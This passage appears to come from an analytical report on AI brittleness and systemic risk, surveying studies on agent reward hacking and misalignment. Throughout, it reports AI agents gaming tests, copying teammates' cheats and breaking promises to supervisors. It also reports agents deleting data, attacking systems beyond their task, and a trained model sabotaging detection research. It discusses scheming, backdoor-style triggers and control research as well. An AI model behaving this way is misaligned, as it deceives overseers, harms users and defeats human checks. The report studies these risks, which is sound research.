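Counts of cheating depend on how well the testers detect it. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, but it used an AI monitor to count the attempts, and the monitor may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This is more reliable than asking a judge, but it would miss any shortcut that nobody planted.

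Agents also cheat much more when they can see that a teammate has cheated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Among agents that were told work passing the visible tests would be accepted, but had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The effect carried over to new problems with no teammates' work in view, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

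A firm that tests one agent alone could therefore badly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat. The agent's good behavior in the test is real, but like a brittle agent's skills, it fails when conditions change.

### Do better models cheat less?

The tracker gives mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat less. Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models on the list cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But newer models also differ from older ones in their training, so greater ability may not explain the drop. Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, yet the two have the same cheating rate.

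AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its tests, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. The differences between developers support this. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first seven places on the tracker, while Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Developers can apparently do much to reduce cheating, at least on tasks like these.

There is also a reasonable argument that gaming gets worse as AI improves, because a stronger system should find more flaws in whatever scores it. The worst offender would then be a very capable, coherent agent rather than a brittle one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) provides some support, finding that with certain safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Astra's successor has the lowest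 cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The two tests involve different models and very different tasks, but together they are a reason not to take a low cheating rate on everyday work as a sign of general restraint.

Suppose an agent tries the honest way first. It cheats only if that fails, if it finds a shortcut, and if it is willing to use it. Its cheating rate is then

(1 − *s*) × *f* × *w*,

where *s* is the chance of honest success, *f* the chance of finding a shortcut and *w* the willingness to use one. The table sets *w* at 50% throughout.

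| Agent | Honest success | Finds a shortcut | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Strong | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| Strong, on an impossible task | 0% | 95% | 48% |
| Jagged | 20% | 95% | 38% |

As an agent gets better at everything, its cheating rate first rises and then falls, which might be why AISI saw no trend. The strong agent cheats rarely only because it rarely needs to, and it may need to more often in practice because firms tend to give stronger agents harder work. In this model, the jagged agent, which is excellent at finding flaws but poor at the job itself, cheats on ordinary work far more than any of the others. Uneven ability can therefore lead to more cheating than either general weakness or general strength.

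The model keeps willingness fixed, but training changes that too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested snapshots of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the work.

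| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. More training had made the model follow the grader more consistently. The snapshots differ from the o3 that customers used, so they can't show how much safety training would reduce this behavior. Still, they are the best evidence here for the opposing view, and they fit Hägele and colleagues' worry that badly specified goals will account for more of the error as models improve.

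Brittleness doesn't make this tendency safe either. A model that tries to please a grader can misjudge what the grader wants, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and do harm that doesn't raise its score.

### When the skill carries over and the rule does not

Unlike reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the score, goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is sound. In the classic example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward, so nothing had taught the agent which was its goal.

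The agent was still good at the game and could jump over obstacles in levels it had never seen. Falling into the first pit would have been a loss of skill, which is a different and usually less dangerous problem. For example, a refund agent that can't operate a new payment system sends no money. It is more worrying if the agent operates the new system well but no longer applies the rule that a person must approve anything above $500, because the rule was written for "refunds" and they are labeled "credits" in the new system. The PocketOS agent may have failed this way when it treated a rule about one kind of destructive command as irrelevant to another.

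Rules may transfer less well than skills. An agent that uses the wrong command in a new system gets an error message and can try again, but when it breaks a rule, often the only result is that it finishes the task sooner. It can therefore correct its skills on the job, but it may keep breaking the rule until somebody notices.

When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Clearer rules would help with such misunderstandings, but they would do less for GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

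### Losing an instruction on a long task

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job, the software that runs the agent may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, and a summary can leave out a rule. If each summary keeps the rule 98% of the time, the rule survives 30 summaries only about 55% of the time.

A summary of an agent's work is much more likely to omit a prohibition than the goal of the task, because nearly every step refers to the goal. A prohibition such as "never delete the originals" may not matter for hours, so it looks like a minor detail. The agent can then keep pursuing the goal without the prohibition. Summer Yue thought this had happened when her agent deleted her email.

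Models can also mishandle an instruction that is still in their context. In 2025, Laban and colleagues found that models did 39% worse on average when they received their instructions bit by bit over a conversation than when they received them all at once. This was mostly because their results became less reliable, and only slightly because they lost ability. The models tested are old, and the experiment concerned requirements rather than prohibitions, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a current agent forgets a rule.

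The 2026 measurements come from shorter tasks. In the Princeton study, even the most accurate agents did worse when the researchers reworded a task, and they broke a rule on up to six tasks in 100 even though the tasks weren't long. Forgetting also can't explain most of the cheating that Ozer and Nti found, because the contradiction between the tests and the specification was nearly always mentioned in the models' reasoning.

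### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and offered dangerous medical advice. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned.

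A control experiment suggests why training on insecure code changes a model's answers to ordinary questions. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the same code had almost no such effect. So the model seems to have learned less from the flaws themselves than from what hiding them implied about the assistant.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reward hacking can have a similar effect. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for research on detecting reward hacking.

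The most successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways. The technique works on the same principle as the teaching examples, because a cheat that the user has allowed implies nothing bad about the assistant.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, such as whether the model would invent a legal violation to get a colleague into trouble. Models that had learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Models trained with the prompt also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that never cheated. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the prompt, so its effect may depend on the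 model or the set-up.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. A model's answers about a rule can be a poor guide to how later training will change the model.

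Remedies can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with a larger amount of harmless conversation. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 22.3% when they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers like code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered "I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly every time, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when "road trip" was changed to "fishing trip".

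Further training on 10,000 harmless examples worked better, leaving misaligned answers in only 0.41% of cases with the code format, though that was still about ten times the rate without it. Inoculation prompts had a stranger side effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with that instruction and almost never without it. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, so they were responding to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning.

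These experiments were small and artificial, and used models that are now old. But they describe a failure that the usual picture of a coherent agent omits. A model can behave well in every standard test and badly when a prompt's wording happens to resemble some of its training data, without hiding anything or detecting that it is being tested.

### How often, and how much damage

The average damage per task from gaming is how often an agent games its tasks multiplied by the average damage each time. An agent that games 10% of its tasks and does $5 of damage each time costs 50 cents per task. One that games 1 task in 1,000 but does $10,000 of damage each time costs $10 per task, twenty times as much. The second agent would still look far better on a tracker of cheating rates.

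Most reported cases are minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. In these complaints, agents overstep their limits far more often than they game a score. The most common label was "overeagerness", at 43%, and 17% of the reports involved destructive actions. The classifier labelled only 217 reports (6%) as reward hacking, although a LessWrong essay of the same title calls the collection "over three thousand examples of reward hacking".

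The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on that label, is that losses are small, thousands of dollars at worst, because people still give AI small jobs. AISI similarly argues that a more capable model that cheats just as often may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. Damage could therefore rise even while the cheating rate falls, especially as firms give more reliable agents riskier work.

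Brittleness makes rare cheating harder to remove. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its runs. A firm that inspects 50 runs has about a 60% chance of finding no cheating. If the agent always cheats when a claim involves a voucher, then once the firm has found the pattern, it can test a repair on a few voucher claims. If the agent cheats at random, the firm would need about 300 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1%.

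## How can many small errors add up to a catastrophe?

An agent that gets one refund wrong does little harm. The harm can be enormous if thousands of firms make the same mistake at once, if one mistake sets off others, or if people who used to catch mistakes stop looking for them.

### When everyone fails at once

Suppose 10,000 firms use AI agents to pay their suppliers, and each firm has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, about 100 firms have one each month. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total is nearly always between 70 and 130. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and they all fail when it does and only then. Each firm's risk is still 1% a month, but all 10,000 now fail together in one month out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other months.

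Both cases average 100 failures a month, but a shared failure takes much longer to repair. If repair companies can fix 300 firms a month, they can easily keep up with independent failures, but they would need nearly three years to fix 10,000 firms that failed at once. A shared failure is also harder to see coming, because a regulator who watched these firms for two years would have a 79% chance of seeing no failures at all.

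Even a slight tendency to fail together matters when there are many firms. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures, *n* the number of firms and *p* the monthly risk, the standard deviation of the total is

√( *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ).

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 10 to 100. Nobody comparing two firms would notice a correlation that small.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same reasoning to finance. When each agent runs its own model, faults average out as the number of agents grows, but a fault in a shared model affects every agent, so adding more agents doesn't average it out. The paper's figures are illustrative, but conventional software has already failed this way. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

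Some kinds of brittleness are less likely than others to cause many errors at once. Failures caused by rounding or server load should be mostly independent, so they would be spread across firms and months. But if the tax authority changes a form, every firm receives the new one in the same week, and copies of one model may all misread it in the same way.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

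Using different models would help less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

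One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

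Those models are now old, but the pattern also appears in recent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, for 400 pairs of answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

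*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge.

Comparing models in pairs can also fail to show how often all of them are wrong together. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, just as if they were independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, while a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. These shared failures covered only 17 problems, though.

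Some of the overlap in errors may come from wrong answers in the test's answer key. When the key is wrong, every good model appears to make the same mistake, and these cases account for a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. If 4% of the key's answers were wrong, they could explain half the errors of a judge that is 92% accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation, but they tested much weaker judges, whose own errors would have far outnumbered the added ones.

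Shared errors also make it harder for one AI to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as right when they match its own. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

Agreement between models is not always harmful. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. But some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same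 people are shut out everywhere, and warns against a quick analogy with crop failure. This objection is reasonable for hiring but less relevant to payments or power supplies, where simultaneous failure is itself the danger.

### When one failure sets off another

Independent errors can also combine if systems depend on one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* identifies two properties that make a system dangerous, complexity and tight coupling. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily understand. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

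Perrow argues that serious accidents are rare but inevitable, and in that sense "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, four things went wrong, each of which would have been easy to handle alone. Together they produced misleading readings. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half the reactor core melted.

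Brittle AI would make the small failures more common. If an accident requires four independent failures to coincide, and AI doubles the chance of each, the accident becomes 16 times as likely.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. They credited this record to leaders who put safety first, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and plenty of backups.

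Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. So the example supports Perrow's theory. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only backups as a way to improve safety. Backups add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966, a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers can often make a system simpler or less tightly coupled instead.

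The high-reliability model also fits AI poorly. Its own proponents say that people in high-reliability organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, but nobody knows that much about why a language model misreads one sentence and not another.

Perrow also gives reasons for optimism. Many of the best-known disasters, including Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical leak, came from large, avoidable mistakes rather than unusual combinations of small ones. Catastrophes also require bad luck. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but the other conditions, such as a large population nearby with no warning, were absent. When some computers failed at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated, which persuaded Perrow that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. However, people had spent years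 preparing for that date, and they will not know in advance when an AI failure will happen.

### Do errors spread between AI agents?

Errors can spread between agents on a team through the messages they send each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid and builds on it. This is more likely when all the agents use the same model, because they share blind spots and tend to miss the same errors.

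Whether an error spreads or dies out can depend on a small difference in how carefully agents check what they receive. Suppose each agent that picks up an error passes it to three others. If each recipient accepts it half the time, one error leads to 1.5 more on average, and about 58 agents pick it up in the tenth round alone. If each accepts it only a fifth of the time, one error leads to 0.6 more and reaches an average of 2.5 agents in total before dying out.

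Experiments confirm that errors can spread this way. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one small error in a team of agents and produced widespread failure. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran teams of agents on the same questions with and without a planted error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They used these measurements to predict which teams and conditions would let errors reach the final answer. Their predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual one, where 1 would be perfect. So a firm may be able to find weak points in a team of agents before they cause an accident. But both experiments used small teams answering questions, so they cannot show whether firms' systems are linked tightly enough for errors to spread across an economy.

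Agents can also create links that nobody designed. OpenAI had put the agents that attacked Hugging Face in separate sandboxes, which should have kept them loosely coupled, but Wijk and colleagues found them sharing a message board. A false belief about the scorer spread there, along with a sense of permission. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but carried on, giving "peers doing it" as one of its reasons.

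In financial markets, traders can make the same errors, and their actions are tightly linked. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that when similar agents trade, their actions change the market that all of them respond to, so errors can compound. This has happened even with much simpler programs. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down by several percent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, which briefly loosened the links between traders.

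### Fewer errors, but more of them missed

A person who checks an AI's work can stop an error before it spreads. But the number of errors that get through can rise even as the AI improves.

| | First AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors | 10 | 100 |
| Share that the reviewer catches | 60% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 4 | 70 |

Each output from the better AI is nearly six times less likely to contain a missed error, but the firm releases more than 17 times as many outputs, so the total number of missed errors rises. Most of the increase comes from the larger volume. A reviewer who still caught 60% of the errors would miss 40 errors.

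The drop from 60% to 30% is invented, but people do miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People also defer to a machine's suggestions. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

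| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

Better AI can make this worse. Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters 44 job applications each to assess, with AI advice of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. Jaggedness adds to the problem because people can't easily tell which tasks an AI is bad at. In a 2023 study of 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave about half of them a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Among them, about 84% of those who worked without AI solved it, compared with 60% to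 70% of those who used it.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who rely on AI may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, but in only 22.4% in the three months after (Budzyń et al., 2025). The study compared 1,443 patients but did not assign them at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

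Randomised experiments show that AI can hinder people from learning new skills. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster on average, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

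These short studies of single skills do not show that a whole profession would forget its work. But a firm that stops training juniors because AI does their tasks could, in ten years, have nobody senior enough to check the AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such dependence "enfeeblement" and classes it as a systemic risk because it can develop without any one AI system behaving badly.

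### Christiano and Kulveit on losing control slowly

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tells two connected stories of how growing dependence on AI could end in catastrophe. In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. But reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, and a company's profit is easier to measure than its value to customers. At first the measures are useful, and people correct them when they go wrong. Over time the systems become too complicated for people to understand, and manipulating the measures, and the people who might object, is rewarded more than doing what was intended. People gradually lose their influence over where society is going, without any single moment of disaster.

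In Christiano's second story, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as good behavior is the best way to gain more influence. Society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster pushes some systems into conditions they were not trained for, and they fail. Their failures disturb other systems, causing "a rapidly cascading series of automation failures".

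*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces people in these roles, firms and states have less reason to treat people well, and votes and purchases may not be enough to make up for that lost incentive. The effects reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change laws in their favour, and the new laws could speed up the replacement of workers.

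Some steps in these accounts require very capable AI, while others only require people to trust it.

| Account | Step | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first story | Institutions use AI to pursue measurable targets | Trust |
| | The targets drift away from what people want | Trust, since even a simple score can mislead |
| | AI manipulates or out-argues people who object | Great ability |
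| Christiano's second story | Some systems behave well in order to gain influence | Ability and a lasting aim |
| | Society cannot function without AI | Trust |
| | A shock makes many systems fail together | Trust and shared weaknesses |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Firms and states no longer need most people | Ability that is reliable enough to replace them |
| | People cannot regain their influence | Dependence on AI, and lost skills or bargaining power |

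The cascade of failures is the part of Christiano's story that best fits brittle AI. The story includes systems that seek influence, but the cascade could happen without them if society relied widely on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and people could no longer do the work by hand.

Brittleness makes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario less likely, at least at first, because a state can't dismiss its officials if the AI replacing them often makes serious mistakes. But this protection is weaker than it looks. If a company replaces 9,800 of its 10,000 employees with AI and keeps 200 to check it, those 200 may have more bargaining power than before, but the rest have lost theirs.

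### Would visible errors keep people involved?

The main objection to this argument is that people stop trusting a machine that keeps making mistakes. If AI is brittle, they should notice its errors, delegate less to it and keep their own skills.

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. Variable performance can also keep people alert. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers supervised an automatic monitoring system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low. People might therefore supervise erratic AI better than AI that is consistently mediocre.

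But this protection requires people to see the errors, and many of the less obvious ones are never noticed. Errors that all the models share are especially easy to miss, because a second AI will confirm the first one's answer. And firms may keep delegating to AI even after they see errors, because each firm bears only part of the harm.

Human review also becomes less protective as AI improves. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day encounters one error a day on average, which is enough to stay alert and in practice. At 0.01%, the average is one error every 100 working days, or about five months, and a reviewer who has seen no errors for that long is unlikely to be reading closely.

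## Can unreliable AI be trusted with safety research?

Missed errors are especially dangerous in AI safety research because a developer may rely on the results when it decides whether its next model is safe to release. AI companies already give models a growing share of their research. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have argued that alignment research will need help from AI.

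*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan could work. People and the current model together estimate the chance that the next model is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor. If each assessment has a 5% chance of clearing a misaligned model, the chance of at least one such mistake in five generations is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and after the first mistake a misaligned model is helping to assess its successor.

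How much an AI's unreliability matters in safety research depends on how well people can check its work. A computer can verify a proof, and another team can repeat a measurement. But neither kind of check can establish whether a test really measures deception, or whether a safety argument has left something out.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written as code, so it hardly matters how erratic the proof's author is. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians otherwise have to take many results on trust, because nobody can personally check every one.

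OpenAI's results in 2026 show the difference that machine-checkable proofs make. In February, an internal model attempted ten research-level problems, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the proofs were hard to check without expert review. OpenAI had used ChatGPT to help verify them. At least five were probably right, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the model had written a Lean proof of every result.

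The October release was far larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. About 45% came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That is about 325 manuscripts, many more than in August, but about 400 have no such code. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the results without formal proofs may be wrong.

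OpenAI took back three of the manuscripts the next day. One had a wrong sign that broke its argument, and the other two relied on the same argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The proof assistant Lean is very good at catching this kind of mistake, since a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before. The three manuscripts are only 0.4% of the total, but others may contain errors that had not been found by then.

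Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one people wanted to prove. It also does not check whether a paper meets academic standards, which was the complaint in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). Experts can usually agree on what a mathematical theorem should state, but nobody yet knows how to write "this model will not deceive people" as a theorem about a large language model.

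### Experiments with a clear score

Much safety research consists of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments and learns from the results. The model under test gets a research problem, such as selecting training data or making another model resist hostile prompts. It describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, which runs it and reports back. Every model works with the same coding agent, so that the scores reflect the choice of experiments and not programming skill.

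There are eight tasks, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. A model's efficiency is

expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score.

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

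These are impressive results, but the tasks were deliberately easy to score. The researchers also supplied the problems, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would choose one worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That comparison is a little unfair to the model because the experts had known the method, and four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Neither the 540 model solutions that the researchers classified nor the experts' solutions contained a newly invented component.

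The most important finding for safety research is that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Suppose a model tries 20 ways of making another AI more honest, running each experiment once, and none of them works. If the honesty score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 will appear to raise the score by about 3.7 points on average. The model could report that as a discovery. TasteVal partly guards against this by computing the final score on hidden data. A safety team could do the same, but it would still have to decide whether its questions measured honesty.

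### Deciding which safety research is good

Models are much worse at judging safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing would score 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that.

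However, the comparison favoured the humans, because researchers could discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, while the models could not. The *TASTE* team confirmed in reply to a commenter that the researchers had agreed more often than chance only after these discussions. The benchmark also measures agreement with expert opinion, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were better. The result is therefore weak evidence that models have poor judgement, though it is good evidence that even experts find this work hard to evaluate.

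### Plausible but wrong

An AI can mislead safety researchers through honest mistakes as well as sabotage. In *The case against AI control research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that honest mistakes are the more likely route to disaster. Control research aims to keep people safe even if their AI is scheming, but Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes from later, much stronger systems. In his scenario, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company's researchers believe it and build the stronger system.

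Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, replied that stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable enough to deserve a substantial share of safety work, perhaps 20%. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the source of their disagreement but had not settled it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easier to fix than the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Brittleness strengthens Wentworth's side, because an AI too erratic to sustain a long deception can still write a convincing but mistaken paper.

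A commenter asked whether people could first test the AI on problems with easily verified answers, such as old puzzles in physics and biology. If it solved them, people might have reason to trust its safety research. One reply was that the AI could make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop about alignment, because training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, and evaluators make predictable mistakes when work is hard to check. OpenAI's theorems and Fable 5's score on TASTE fit that prediction, though they come from different models.

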